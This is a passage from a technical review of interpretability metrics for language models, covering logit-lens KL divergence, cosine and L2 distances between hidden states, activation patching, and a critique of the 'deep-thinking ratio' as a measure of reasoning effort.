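The cosine distance between logits rises throughout in GPT-2 but falls late in the other two models. This distance is hard to interpret because adding the same constant to every logit changes it but leaves the output distributions unchanged. For example, the logits (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) have a cosine distance of 1, and adding 10 to every logit reduces it to 0.01.

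### Generic tokens in the middle layers

KL divergence can be small in the middle layers because the lens often gives most of the probability to words that could follow almost anything. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. At the last word of "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the lens ranks words like "not" and "more" at the top for both sentences, with no sign that one is about food and the other about an animal.

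Tuomi's method subtracts one hidden state from the other before applying the unembedding. The hot-minus-cold difference gives food words such as "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8 on, and the reverse gives words such as "grooming" and "Paw". This works because the unembedding is linear:

$$W_U(h_1 - h_2) = W_U h_1 - W_U h_2$$

A logit that is the same for both states cancels in the difference between their logits, however large it is. It still affects the KL divergence, which weights each change in a logit by the token's probability. Suppose the vocabulary is "not", "fried" and "grooming", and the lens gives logits of (10, 4, 0) for the first sentence and (10, 0, 4) for the second. "Not" has over 99 per cent of the probability in both, so the KL divergence is only 0.01 nats. If a later layer lowers only the logit of "not", to 0 in both sentences, the difference between the logits is still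 (0, 4, −4), but the KL divergence rises to 3.79 nats.

The method also separates the two senses of "bank". At layer 24, the difference between "bank" in "The steep bank was" and "bank" in "The closed bank was" gives "slopes" and "erosion" on one side and "doors" on the other. But "steep" and "closed" are also among the top tokens, so part of the reading may just repeat the adjectives.

#### Limits of reading differences as tokens

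The specific words in a reading vary with a model's random starting weights. Tuomi read four contrasts, such as "wonderful" against "terrible", in five Pythia-410M models that differ only in those weights. On average, two models' top-ten lists shared about one and a half tokens, an overlap of 0.08 when measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens. Yet in all 20 combinations of model and contrast, the difference favoured words for the right concept over words for its opposite. Tuomi recommends relying on such a test of the concept rather than on the top tokens. This is especially important because the published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings.

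Some differences do not appear as tokens. At "dog", before the model reaches "was", "fried" ranked first in the hot-minus-cold difference in Phi-2, but the highest-ranked food word was only 17th in Pythia-1.4B and 60th in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A linear probe trained to tell food nouns from animal nouns still classified "hot dog" as food and "cold dog" as an animal in all three models, with at least 99 per cent confidence.

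A late hidden state can also hold content that its own prediction doesn't reveal. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", but the difference between the hidden states at "Japan" gives place words on one side and money words on the other. One token later, the model predicts city names for the first sentence and currencies for the second. A KL divergence measured at "Japan" would largely miss this distinction, even though it determines the next prediction.

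### Whether the late rise in KL divergence comes from vector length

Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding and applying softmax, and do not mention a final normalisation in between. If they left it out, KL divergence could rise with depth simply because the norms of the hidden states grow, which makes the predictions more confident. The 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers.

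The toy model from earlier, with its unread third coordinate, can reproduce this pattern. Suppose two contexts give the states (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) at a middle layer, and (5, 0, 12) and (0, 5, 12) at a late one.

| Layer | Cosine distance | KL without normalisation (nats) | KL with RMSNorm (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Late | 0.15 | 4.90 | 0.16 |

Without normalisation, cosine distance falls while KL divergence rises more than tenfold. With normalisation, both fall.

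The size of the GPT-2 values suggests that length did play a part. If the logarithms are natural, 16.45 is the KL divergence we would get if one sentence made a token certain and the other gave it a probability of about one in 14 million. Even a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary would give the token one in 50,257. The infinite values in the larger models point the same way, since Scott and colleagues attribute them to distributions that were almost certain of one token. (They also added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. This should have kept every value below about 23 nats, so it is unclear how infinite values arose.)

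Discarding the infinite values cannot have created the late rise, because they were the largest values. But the ranks only show that late values tend to be higher than early ones, not by how much. Repeating the measurement with the final normalisation would show how much of the rise comes from a change in the predictions. Tuomi also skips the normalisation, but it matters less there because multiplying a vector by a constant doesn't change the order of its top tokens.

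#### How the pairs were chosen

Scott and colleagues kept a pair only if the KL divergence between the two sentences' next-token predictions exceeded 0.5. This favours pairs with a large divergence at the end of the model and puts no condition on cosine distance. But the filter was mild, since the threshold is far below the average of about 16 late in the model. In GPT-2, 167 of 190 candidate homonym pairs and 93 of 97 polyseme pairs passed all the checks, including those on tokenisation.

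Another problem is that the list of sentences includes the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which passed the filter for all three models. These models read from left to right, so the hidden state at "pen" is identical in both sentences, and both measures are zero there. The pair could pass only if the filter compared predictions at a later word, in which case it did not directly select for divergence at the ambiguous word. Pairs like this one lower the averages of both measures at every layer.

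The degrees of freedom for GPT-2's homonyms imply about 2,000 measurements of cosine distance but only about 1,100 of KL divergence, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Whether the late fall in cosine distance concerns meaning

To check that the distances reflect more than word order, Scott and colleagues compared the same word across reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They ran this check only on Llama's hidden states. The median cosine distance for the reordered words was 0.113 in early layers, 0.223 in middle layers and 0.190 in late layers, compared with 0.483, 0.546 and 0.482 for homonyms. Homonyms were further apart at every layer, so word order alone doesn't explain their separation.

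But the distance between states also falls late for the control words, which keep the same meaning in both contexts. It falls by 15 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the homonyms. This suggests that the late fall occurs for any word in two contexts, not only for ambiguous words.

Scott and colleagues also did not correct for anisotropy, the tendency of unrelated hidden states to point in similar directions. They argue that a correction would strengthen their result, because earlier work found that anisotropy in such models is highest in the middle layers, where their cosine distances peak. This is plausible, but they did not measure anisotropy in their own data.

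Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, did make such a correction. They also compared uses of a word in the same sense, to separate the effect of changing the meaning from the effect of changing the sentence. For each of 100 English homonyms, they used ten sentences per sense. Their score is the average angular similarity between uses in the same sense minus the average between uses in different senses, after subtracting a baseline for random words from each average.

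The score peaked at layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and at layer 6 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. In three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it peaked between 29 and 39 per cent of the way through and fell in the higher layers. These results support the idea that the separation of senses falls in later layers, though it doesn't always peak in the middle. But in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the score was highest at the last layer.

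#### Comparing layers and comparing pairs

A lower average cosine distance doesn't make cosine a worse guide to which pairs of states differ most in their predictions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested that relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop. At each layer, they measured the distances between the hidden states at that last token and checked whether the pairs of passages that were furthest apart also had the largest symmetric KL divergence between the model's final predictions.

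The correlation was positive and grew with depth for both angles and L2 distance. This is consistent with the results of Scott and colleagues, who compared averages across layers, because the distances at a late layer can all shrink while their ranking comes to match the ranking of differences in prediction more closely. A cosine distance of 0.4 at a late layer may therefore correspond to a larger difference in prediction than 0.6 at a middle layer, but cosine distance can still be useful for ranking pairs within the late layer.

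Scott and colleagues suggest that search and retrieval systems might separate word senses better with middle-layer vectors, but they did not test this. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) makes more modest use of the study, with a toolkit that plots the separation of a word's uses at every layer instead of only the last.

### What activation patching adds

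Scott and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the late hidden states still determine the prediction. They copied the hidden state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the model's run on the other, let the remaining layers process it, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. They wrote new sentence pairs with the word in the same position and kept only those whose predictions had a KL divergence above 1, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model. The table shows the average share of the top ten predicted tokens that matched those for the sentence the state came from, with homonyms patched in both directions.

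| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

Scott and colleagues treat the KL values in late layers as causal evidence that the distinction between senses survives even though the hidden states have moved closer together. But a model computes its prediction at a position only from the final hidden state there, so swapping that state after the last layer replaces the whole prediction, whatever the angle between the two states. A few layers earlier, little computation remains to undo the swap. Two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense would give the same result if they led to different next words.

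The second measure, swap effectiveness, has the same limitation. It divides the KL divergence between the new and original predictions by the KL divergence between the new prediction and the prediction for the source sentence. The denominator approaches zero near the last layer, so the ratio has to become very large. It reached about 300 to 1,300 in the late layers.

The result also depends on where the researcher reads the prediction. Tuomi replaced hidden states in "The hot dog was" with those from "The cold dog was" and measured the total probability of food words after "was", which was 0.16 before any replacement. Replacing the state at "dog" reduced it to 0.00 at layer 2 but only to 0.13 at layer 20. Replacing the state at "was" had no effect at layer 2 and reduced it to 0.00 at layer 20. By layer 20, attention had copied the relevant information from "dog" to "was". Scott and colleagues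 found a near-complete effect in late layers, which implies that they read the prediction at the ambiguous word itself.

Haim and McNamee found a similar shift when they steered models on questions such as "Which month comes three months after May?" Changing the state at the starting month had the most effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing it at the last token had the most effect in the final third.

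The patching experiment is most informative at the middle layers, because much of the computation remains to be done. Copying a state there produced at least two thirds of the source sentence's top ten tokens. The middle states therefore contain much of what determines the final prediction, even though the lens distributions diverge further in later layers.

### Removing one layer at a time

In a final experiment, Scott and colleagues set the hidden states at one layer to zero and measured how much each distance shrank in the layers after it. They always left the first two to four layers intact.

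In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all the cosine distance between hidden states, while zeroing a late layer removed only about 5 to 11 per cent. In Llama, zeroing an early layer reduced cosine distance by only about 8 per cent, a middle layer by 14 per cent and a late layer by 4 per cent, but KL divergence fell by 95 to 100 per cent whichever layer was zeroed. Scott and colleagues conclude that Llama's representations are robust but its predictions are fragile. They found no architectural explanation, since Llama and Qwen share most of their design.

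The conclusion depends on which positions were set to zero, and the paper's description of the method doesn't specify them. Zeroing every position would have removed all information about both sentences, so all later differences between the contexts should have disappeared. That fits the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen but not Llama's 8 per cent.

Vector length could also explain part of the contrast in Llama. Setting a hidden state to zero discards the length it has built up, so later states may be shorter. Without the final normalisation, shorter states alone could greatly reduce the KL divergence while leaving the cosine distance unchanged.

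## Measuring reasoning effort by the layer at which a prediction settles

Scott and colleagues compared two sentences at the same layer. Researchers also compare the layers of a single run to see how late in the network a prediction settles. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this to measure how hard a model is thinking. They tried comparing layers with JSD, KL divergence and cosine distance, and JSD gave by far the best results. But they applied the same cutoff to all three measures, whose scales differ, so it is unclear how much of JSD's advantage comes from the measure itself.

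Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The length of the chain is one measure of effort, but longer chains are often less accurate. Chen and colleagues instead looked at how the model produces each token. A model runs every token through all its layers, but its prediction may stop changing at an early layer or a late one. They treat changes in late layers as a sign of more thinking.

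### The deep-thinking ratio

For each token in a response, Chen and colleagues use the logit lens to turn the hidden state at every layer $\ell$ into a distribution $p_\ell$. They then measure its JSD from the final layer's distribution $p_L$ and keep the lowest value so far:

$$D_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}(p_L, p_\ell), \qquad \bar D_\ell = \min_{j\le \ell} D_j$$

The token settles at the first layer where $\bar D_\ell$ is at most 0.5. If it settles at layer $\lceil 0.85L\rceil$ or later, it is a deep-thinking token. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, these are the last six layers. The deep-thinking ratio of a response is the share of its tokens that settle this late.

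Suppose a model with ten layers and 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary has written "7 + 6 =" and is practically certain that "13" comes next. If we treat its final probability as exactly 1, both divergences depend only on the probability $q$ that a layer gives to "13". In bits, they are

$$\mathrm{JSD} = 1 - \tfrac12\big[(1+q)\log_2(1+q) - q\log_2 q\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell) = -\log_2 q$$

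In this invented example, layer 1 spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

| Layer | Probability of "13" | JSD | Lowest JSD so far | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
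| 8 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest value so far first drops below 0.5 at layer 9. This is a deep-thinking token because the cutoff is also layer 9 (0.85 times 10, rounded up).

The running minimum has no effect on the result, because it first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the JSD itself. Chen and colleagues introduce it "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but the rule is lenient, since one layer at or below the cutoff is enough. If layer 6 had given "13" a probability of 0.35, the JSD there would have been 0.44 and the token would have settled at layer 6, even though layers 7 and 8 are above the cutoff.

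The paper is unclear about two details needed to reproduce the measure. It doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its example values go up to 0.96, which is possible in bits but not in nats, where the maximum is 0.69. The base affects the cutoff, since 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits. The paper also defines the depth condition with $\lceil 0.85L\rceil$ but uses $\lceil (1-0.85)L\rceil$ in its pseudocode, which for 36 layers would include everything from layer 6 onwards. The definition fits the paper's description of late settling.

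#### The missing normalisation

Chen and colleagues' formula for $p_\ell$ has no final normalisation between the hidden state and the unembedding, and the paper doesn't mention one elsewhere. If the calculation followed the formula, the settling layer depends partly on the length of the hidden state. Suppose the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, and the final state gives "13" a logit of 20 and every other token a logit of 0. The probability of "13" is then 0.9996. An earlier state with the same direction and half the length gives "13" a logit of 10 and a probability of only 0.10. The JSD between the two distributions is 0.76, so the token hasn't settled at the earlier layer. RMSNorm would make the two states identical and the JSD zero.

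The norms of hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, so without normalisation some tokens may settle late only because their norms take that many layers to become large enough. The pseudocode samples each token from $p_L$, so $p_L$ should be the model's real output distribution, which includes the normalisation. If so, the method also compares a normalised final state with unnormalised earlier ones. Even with normalisation, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, but this matters less here because the measure depends only on whether a token settles before the last 15 per cent of the layers.

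### Correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning levels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 responses per question, sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio, and calculated the correlation between the ratio and the average accuracy across the bins. They did the same for several simpler measures.

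| Measure | Mean correlation with accuracy | Negative results out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.683 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Shortness of the response | 0.594 | 3 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 | 10 |

Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's final distribution, so it needs no intermediate layers. The deep-thinking ratio has the highest mean, but its lead over self-certainty or over preferring shorter responses is modest. Its two negative results are both on AIME 2024: −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

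The ratio may also depend on length. Chen and colleagues observed that an answer such as "13" tends to settle earlier once it has already appeared in the response. A long response that repeats itself will therefore tend to have a lower ratio. In their example from AIME 2025, the ratio was 13.9 per cent for a wrong response of 27,724 tokens and 19.0 per cent for a correct one of 3,725 tokens. They don't report correlations with length held constant.

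A second experiment is less exposed to this problem because it measures the ratio over the same number of tokens in every response and compares only responses to the same question. For each question, the researchers sampled 48 responses, ranked them by the ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among the top half. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level scored 94.7 per cent with this method, compared with 92.7 for a vote over all 48 responses and 87.3 when the responses were ranked by self-certainty. Stopping the other half early also cut the number of generated tokens by about half. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the two-point gain over the full vote amounts to less than one question, and another table in the paper gives the full vote's score as 90.0.

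#### What happens at higher reasoning levels

In GPT-OSS-120B, responses at the high reasoning level had lower ratios than those at the low level, and better accuracy, on both AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. If the ratio measured effort, it should have risen when the user asked for more effort. Within each level, though, responses with higher ratios were more accurate, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.98.

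Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher levels spread the work over more tokens, each of which needs less revision. They add that longer responses increase the ratio's denominator, but this lowers the ratio only if the extra tokens settle late less often than the others. They conclude that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings. It is therefore more useful for choosing which of several similar responses to trust than for measuring a model's total effort.

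### JSD, KL divergence and cosine distance in the same role

For GPT-OSS-120B at the medium reasoning level, Chen and colleagues replaced JSD with either the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell)$ or the cosine distance between the hidden states at layers $\ell$ and $L$, without projecting them to tokens. They left everything else unchanged.

| Measure | Correlation, AIME 2025 | Correlation, HMMT 2025 | Approximate share of tokens that settle late |
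|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 | 14–18% |
| Cosine distance | 0.633 | 0.172 | 6–8% |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 | 35–40% |

On AIME 2025, responses with more late-settling tokens are more accurate when settling is measured with JSD, but less accurate when it is measured with KL divergence. With cosine distance, the relation between late settling and accuracy falls between these two results on AIME 2025 and is almost absent on HMMT 2025.

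#### Whether KL divergence becomes too small

Chen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence is unstable because early predictions are flat, giving some probability to many tokens that the final layer rules out. As a result, they argue, KL divergence "can become artificially small".

The invented example shows the opposite. At layer 1 the distribution is flat, and the KL divergence from the final distribution is 17.6 bits, the highest value in the table. If the final layer is certain of one token, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the earlier layer gives to that token, so it is small only if that probability is already high. The flat prediction's 17.6 bits is far above a cutoff of 0.5, although a confidently wrong prediction would have an even higher divergence. For example, one that gave "13" a probability of one in a billion would have a divergence of 30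 bits.

Nor can KL divergence be too small relative to JSD. If $M$ is the equal mixture of $P$ and $Q$, the definitions give

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) + 2\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,Q)$$

The last term is never negative, so KL divergence is always at least twice the JSD in the same units. A token can therefore never settle earlier by KL divergence than by JSD at the same cutoff, even if JSD is in bits and KL divergence in nats. The reported results are consistent with this, since the share of tokens that settled late was more than twice as high with KL divergence as with JSD. Artificially small KL values would have lowered that share.

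The explanation is partly correct, because KL divergence in this direction gives little weight to tokens that the final layer rejects. But any probability an early layer gives to those tokens is taken from the token the final layer favours, and that greatly increases the divergence.

#### One cutoff on three scales

A more likely problem is that a cutoff of 0.5 is much stricter for KL divergence than for JSD. If the final layer is certain of a token, the JSD falls to 0.5 bits once an earlier layer gives that token a probability of about 0.29. The KL divergence falls to 0.5 bits only when that probability reaches about 0.71, and to 0.5 nats only when it reaches about 0.61.

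The choice of divergence can change how the invented token is classified. If layer 8 gave "13" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.20, the JSD there would be 0.40, so the token would settle at layer 8 and no longer count as deep thinking. The KL divergence would be 1.3 bits at layer 8 and 0.7 at layer 9, so by that measure the token would settle at layer 10 and still count.

Chen and colleagues' tests show how much the cutoff matters. For GPT-OSS-20B at the high reasoning level on GPQA-Diamond, the JSD version's correlation with accuracy was 0.820 with a cutoff of 0.75 and 0.962 with 0.5, but only 0.012 with 0.25. Since KL divergence is at least twice the JSD, any layer that passes a KL cutoff of 0.5 bits has a JSD of at most 0.25, so the KL version was at least as strict as the JSD version with a cutoff of 0.25. The negative correlation on AIME 2025 may therefore come from the cutoff and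 not from the measure, though this doesn't prove that a higher cutoff would improve the KL results, because the test used a different model and benchmark. The depth condition mattered less, with correlations from 0.916 to 0.979 for depth fractions between 0.8 and 0.95.

For cosine distance, a cutoff of 0.5 means the hidden state is within 60 degrees of the final one. How strict this is depends on how similar unrelated states are. In a model as anisotropic as Qwen3-8B, nearly any two states from the same layer would meet the cutoff. Chen and colleagues don't report this baseline for GPT-OSS-120B, or how close its layers are to each other. Only 6 to 8 per cent of tokens settled late by cosine distance, which suggests the cutoff was too easy to meet. They didn't test other cutoffs for cosine distance.

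The researchers tested the cutoff for JSD and reused it for the other two measures. It would be fairer to choose a cutoff for each measure so that the same share of tokens settles late, say 15 per cent, and then compare the correlations. Another option is to tune each cutoff on one set of questions and test it on another. Averaging the distance over all layers would avoid cutoffs, but the average would still depend on the measure's scale, because JSD and KL divergence weight equal changes in probability differently, especially where two distributions barely overlap.

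#### How much five bins can show

Each correlation in the comparison comes from only five points, one per bin. With five independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. The JSD correlation on HMMT 2025 is above this threshold, the one on AIME 2025 is just below it, and all four for KL divergence and cosine distance are well below it. The threshold is only a rough guide because Chen and colleagues averaged over 30 random seeds, which makes the points steadier. Still, the −0.698 for KL divergence is weak evidence of a negative relation.

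The paper reports JSD correlations of 0.869 and 0.895 in this comparison but 0.862 and 0.941 in its main results for the same model and benchmarks, and it doesn't explain the difference. Variation of that size alone is unlikely to account for the large gap between JSD and cosine distance on HMMT 2025. But the comparison covers only one model at one reasoning level on two sets of mathematics questions, so it can't establish a general ranking of the measures.

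Binning also hides how well the ratio predicts the accuracy of a single response. Average accuracy over hundreds of responses can rise steadily from bin to bin even if the ratio only weakly predicts whether any one of them is correct. The paper does not specify whether the bins pool responses from different questions. If they do, some of the correlation could also arise because easier questions produce higher ratios.

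### Later use and criticism

Other researchers have started to use the ratio, but nobody seems to have independently replicated its correlation with accuracy. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which compares the effort of reasoning models with that of people, measures effort by token count and suggests, without testing it, that the depth at which tokens settle may be a better measure.

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, applied the method to three smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They kept the cutoff of 0.5 and the depth fraction of 0.85 but changed the method by applying the final RMSNorm before the unembedding and requiring the JSD to stay below the cutoff at every later layer. Under this rule, the invented token with a dip at layer 6 settles at layer 9 and counts as deep thinking. The two papers' ratios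 are therefore not directly comparable.

They argue that the measure "fires on too many tokens" to be useful alone. They combined it with a search for tokens whose final hidden state has an unusually strong statistical link to the correct answer. In ten combinations of model and subject, 63 to 94 per cent of the tokens this search found were also deep-thinking tokens, but they made up on average only 1 to 10 per cent of the deep-thinking tokens in a response.

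Yauw and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that tokens important for the answer also need more computation. Whether it is depends on how many tokens settle late overall. If 80 per cent of all tokens settled late, about 80 per cent of a random selection would too. The main results don't include this comparison, which is especially needed given the complaint that the measure selects too many tokens.

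### Settling in output space and in latent space

Chen and colleagues wanted to know when a prediction settles. A prediction is a distribution over tokens, so a measure that compares output distributions fits this question. Cosine distance instead shows when the hidden state reaches roughly its final direction, which can happen before or after the prediction settles.

In the earlier three-coordinate toy model without normalisation, the state (9, 12, 0) gives token B a probability of 0.95, and (12, 9, 0) gives token A the same probability. If the first is an intermediate state and the second is the final one, the cosine distance is only 0.04, so the state has settled by that measure. But the JSD is 0.72 bits, because the predicted token changes from B to A. The earlier pair (2, 0, 4) and (2, 0, 0) shows the opposite: the predictions are identical, but the state hasn't settled by cosine distance.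 A real model could do something similar in its last few layers by erasing content that contributes little to the logits, like the long attention-sink vector that Cancedda found.

The earlier *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025) also scores reasoning depth by the JSD between early and final layers, but justifies it as a proxy for the length of the hidden state's path through latent space. This assumes that the two kinds of settling are closely linked. JSD is poorly suited to measuring the path, which has to be measured from the hidden states themselves. In the ten-layer example, the probability of "13" rises 2,000-fold from layer 1 to layer 4 while the JSD falls by only 0.04. JSD can also miss movement in unread directions altogether.

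Unlike the settling of a prediction, the accuracy of an answer isn't defined in terms of hidden states or output distributions. JSD's higher correlation with accuracy is therefore an empirical result, and it would be useful if it held up with matched cutoffs and more models. But the comparison covers only one way of using hidden states, which records only whether each token passes a fixed angle before the last 15 per cent of the layers. Other measures of hidden-state movement may predict correct answers.

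## Length or direction: L2 against cosine on hidden-state paths

A hidden state can lengthen without turning, or turn towards its final direction without getting closer to its final position. L2 distance reflects changes in both length and direction, while cosine distance reflects only changes in direction, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same path of hidden states, whether across layers or from token to token. Two studies from 2026 conclude that direction alone is a poor guide to whether a model is reasoning correctly, but their experiments don't rule out explanations other than length.

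### A flat L2 distance with an improving direction

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the hidden state at each layer with the final state at the same token position. Let the current state $x$ have length $r$, the final state $y$ have length $R$, and the cosine between them be $c$. Expanding the squared L2 distance and dividing by $R^2$ gives

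$$\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{R^2} = \left(\frac rR\right)^2 + 1 - 2\,\frac rR\,c$$

If $r/R = 2c$ all along a path, the first and last terms cancel, and the relative distance stays at 1 whatever the value of $c$. A vector of zeros is also at a relative distance of 1, so by L2 distance a state on this path is never closer to its destination than a vector of zeros is, even as the state turns towards the destination.

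The same expression splits into a part that depends only on the two lengths and a part that also depends on the direction:

$$\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{R^2} = \left(1-\frac rR\right)^2 + 2\,\frac rR\,(1-c)$$

| Cosine $c$ | Relative length $r/R$ | Length term | Direction term | Relative L2 distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.8 |
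| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.6 |

The angle narrows from 84 to 66 degrees, but the direction term grows because it multiplies the cosine distance by the length, which increases. At a fixed angle, the L2 distance is smallest when $r/R$ equals $c$. Lengthening the state beyond that point increases its L2 distance from the destination, even though the state must lengthen to reach it.

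### Paths through six models

To see whether real models follow such paths, Mudarisov and colleagues ran 1,024 web passages of 256 tokens through Gemma-2B and 7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and recorded the last token's state after every layer. For each state, they counted as competitors any final states from the other 1,023 passages that were closer to it than its own passage's final state.

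From the first layer on, the hidden state was closer to the passage's own final state than to the average alternative by both measures. But by L2 distance, five of the six models still had hundreds of competitors over much of their depth, and the number often fell earlier by cosine distance. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the hidden state's direction moved closer to that of the final state while the L2 distance between them stayed nearly constant, as in the table.

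A small turn toward its own final state can eliminate most of a hidden state's competitors, meaning the alternative final states that have a higher cosine with it. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.016. Suppose the 1,023 alternative final states all have the same length and random directions. A hidden state then has, on average, about 270 competitors when its cosine with its own final state is 0.01, about 100 at 0.02, and fewer than one at 0.05. Its relative L2 distance to its own final state can stay at 1 across all three cases.

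In this idealised case the number of L2 competitors falls just as fast, because the alternatives get further away. The flat L2 curve is misleading only when viewed without a comparison. In real models the final states differ in length and are not spread evenly. Assuming random directions gave the worst predictions of cosine competitor counts in five of the six models.

The paths also look different under the two measures. Mudarisov and colleagues proved that a state moving in a straight line towards its final position never gains a new competitor by either measure. By cosine distance, new competitors kept appearing even at depths where the average number of competitors was falling, especially in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so those paths are not straight. New competitors were rare by L2 distance through much of the network. Someone who used only L2 might conclude that the model steadily rules out alternatives,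 even though the state's direction also turns back towards some of them.

#### Final states and predictions

Mudarisov and colleagues took pairs of passages and compared the distance between their final states with the KL divergence between their output distributions. Both L2 and cosine distance tended to increase with KL divergence. For cosine distance, the correlation ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a straight-line fit on cosine distance would account for 6 to 40 per cent of the variation in KL divergence.

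Another test favoured cosine more clearly. For each passage, the researchers ranked the possible next tokens by probability, then found other passages for which each token was the top prediction. In all six models, the less likely the token was, the greater the cosine distance between the final states of those passages and that of the original. With L2 distance, the trend was statistically significant in only four models. We would expect this at the last layer, because the final normalisation removes most or all of the effect of a state's length before the unembedding.

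### Distances between prompts

Length also affects comparisons of different prompts. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports distances between the hidden states of pairs of prompts at each layer. L2 distances generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens alike, mainly because all the states grew longer. Differences between topics became visible with centred cosine distance, which subtracts the average state before measuring the angle.

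*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, where the distance from each state to its nearest neighbour grew across the layers much as the states' average length did. If every state's length grows by 4.5 per cent per layer, the rate reported earlier for GPT2-XL, and no state changes direction, every L2 distance is still about four times as large after 32 layers. A rising L2 curve alone is therefore not evidence that a model is separating the prompts by meaning.

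Any component that two states share cancels in their L2 distance but not in their cosine, as in the earlier example with a large shared coordinate. Centring therefore changes cosine but not L2, so raw L2 and centred cosine differ only in how they treat the lengths of the centred states.

When all hidden states grow longer by the same factor from one layer to the next, L2 distances become hard to compare across layers, but their order within a layer doesn't change. Dividing each L2 distance by the average length of the states at that layer removes this shared growth while keeping the differences in length between individual states, which cosine discards.

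### Movement from token to token as a sign of correct reasoning

In the comparison of reasoning-effort measures, cosine distance between layers predicted accuracy less well than JSD, but that test used only one cutoff. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, instead measured how far a model's hidden states move as it writes a response, with no cutoff and no projection to tokens. Their score, StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), combines two L2 distances:

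$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^\ell - h_{t-1}^\ell\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^\ell - h_t^{\ell-1}\rVert$$

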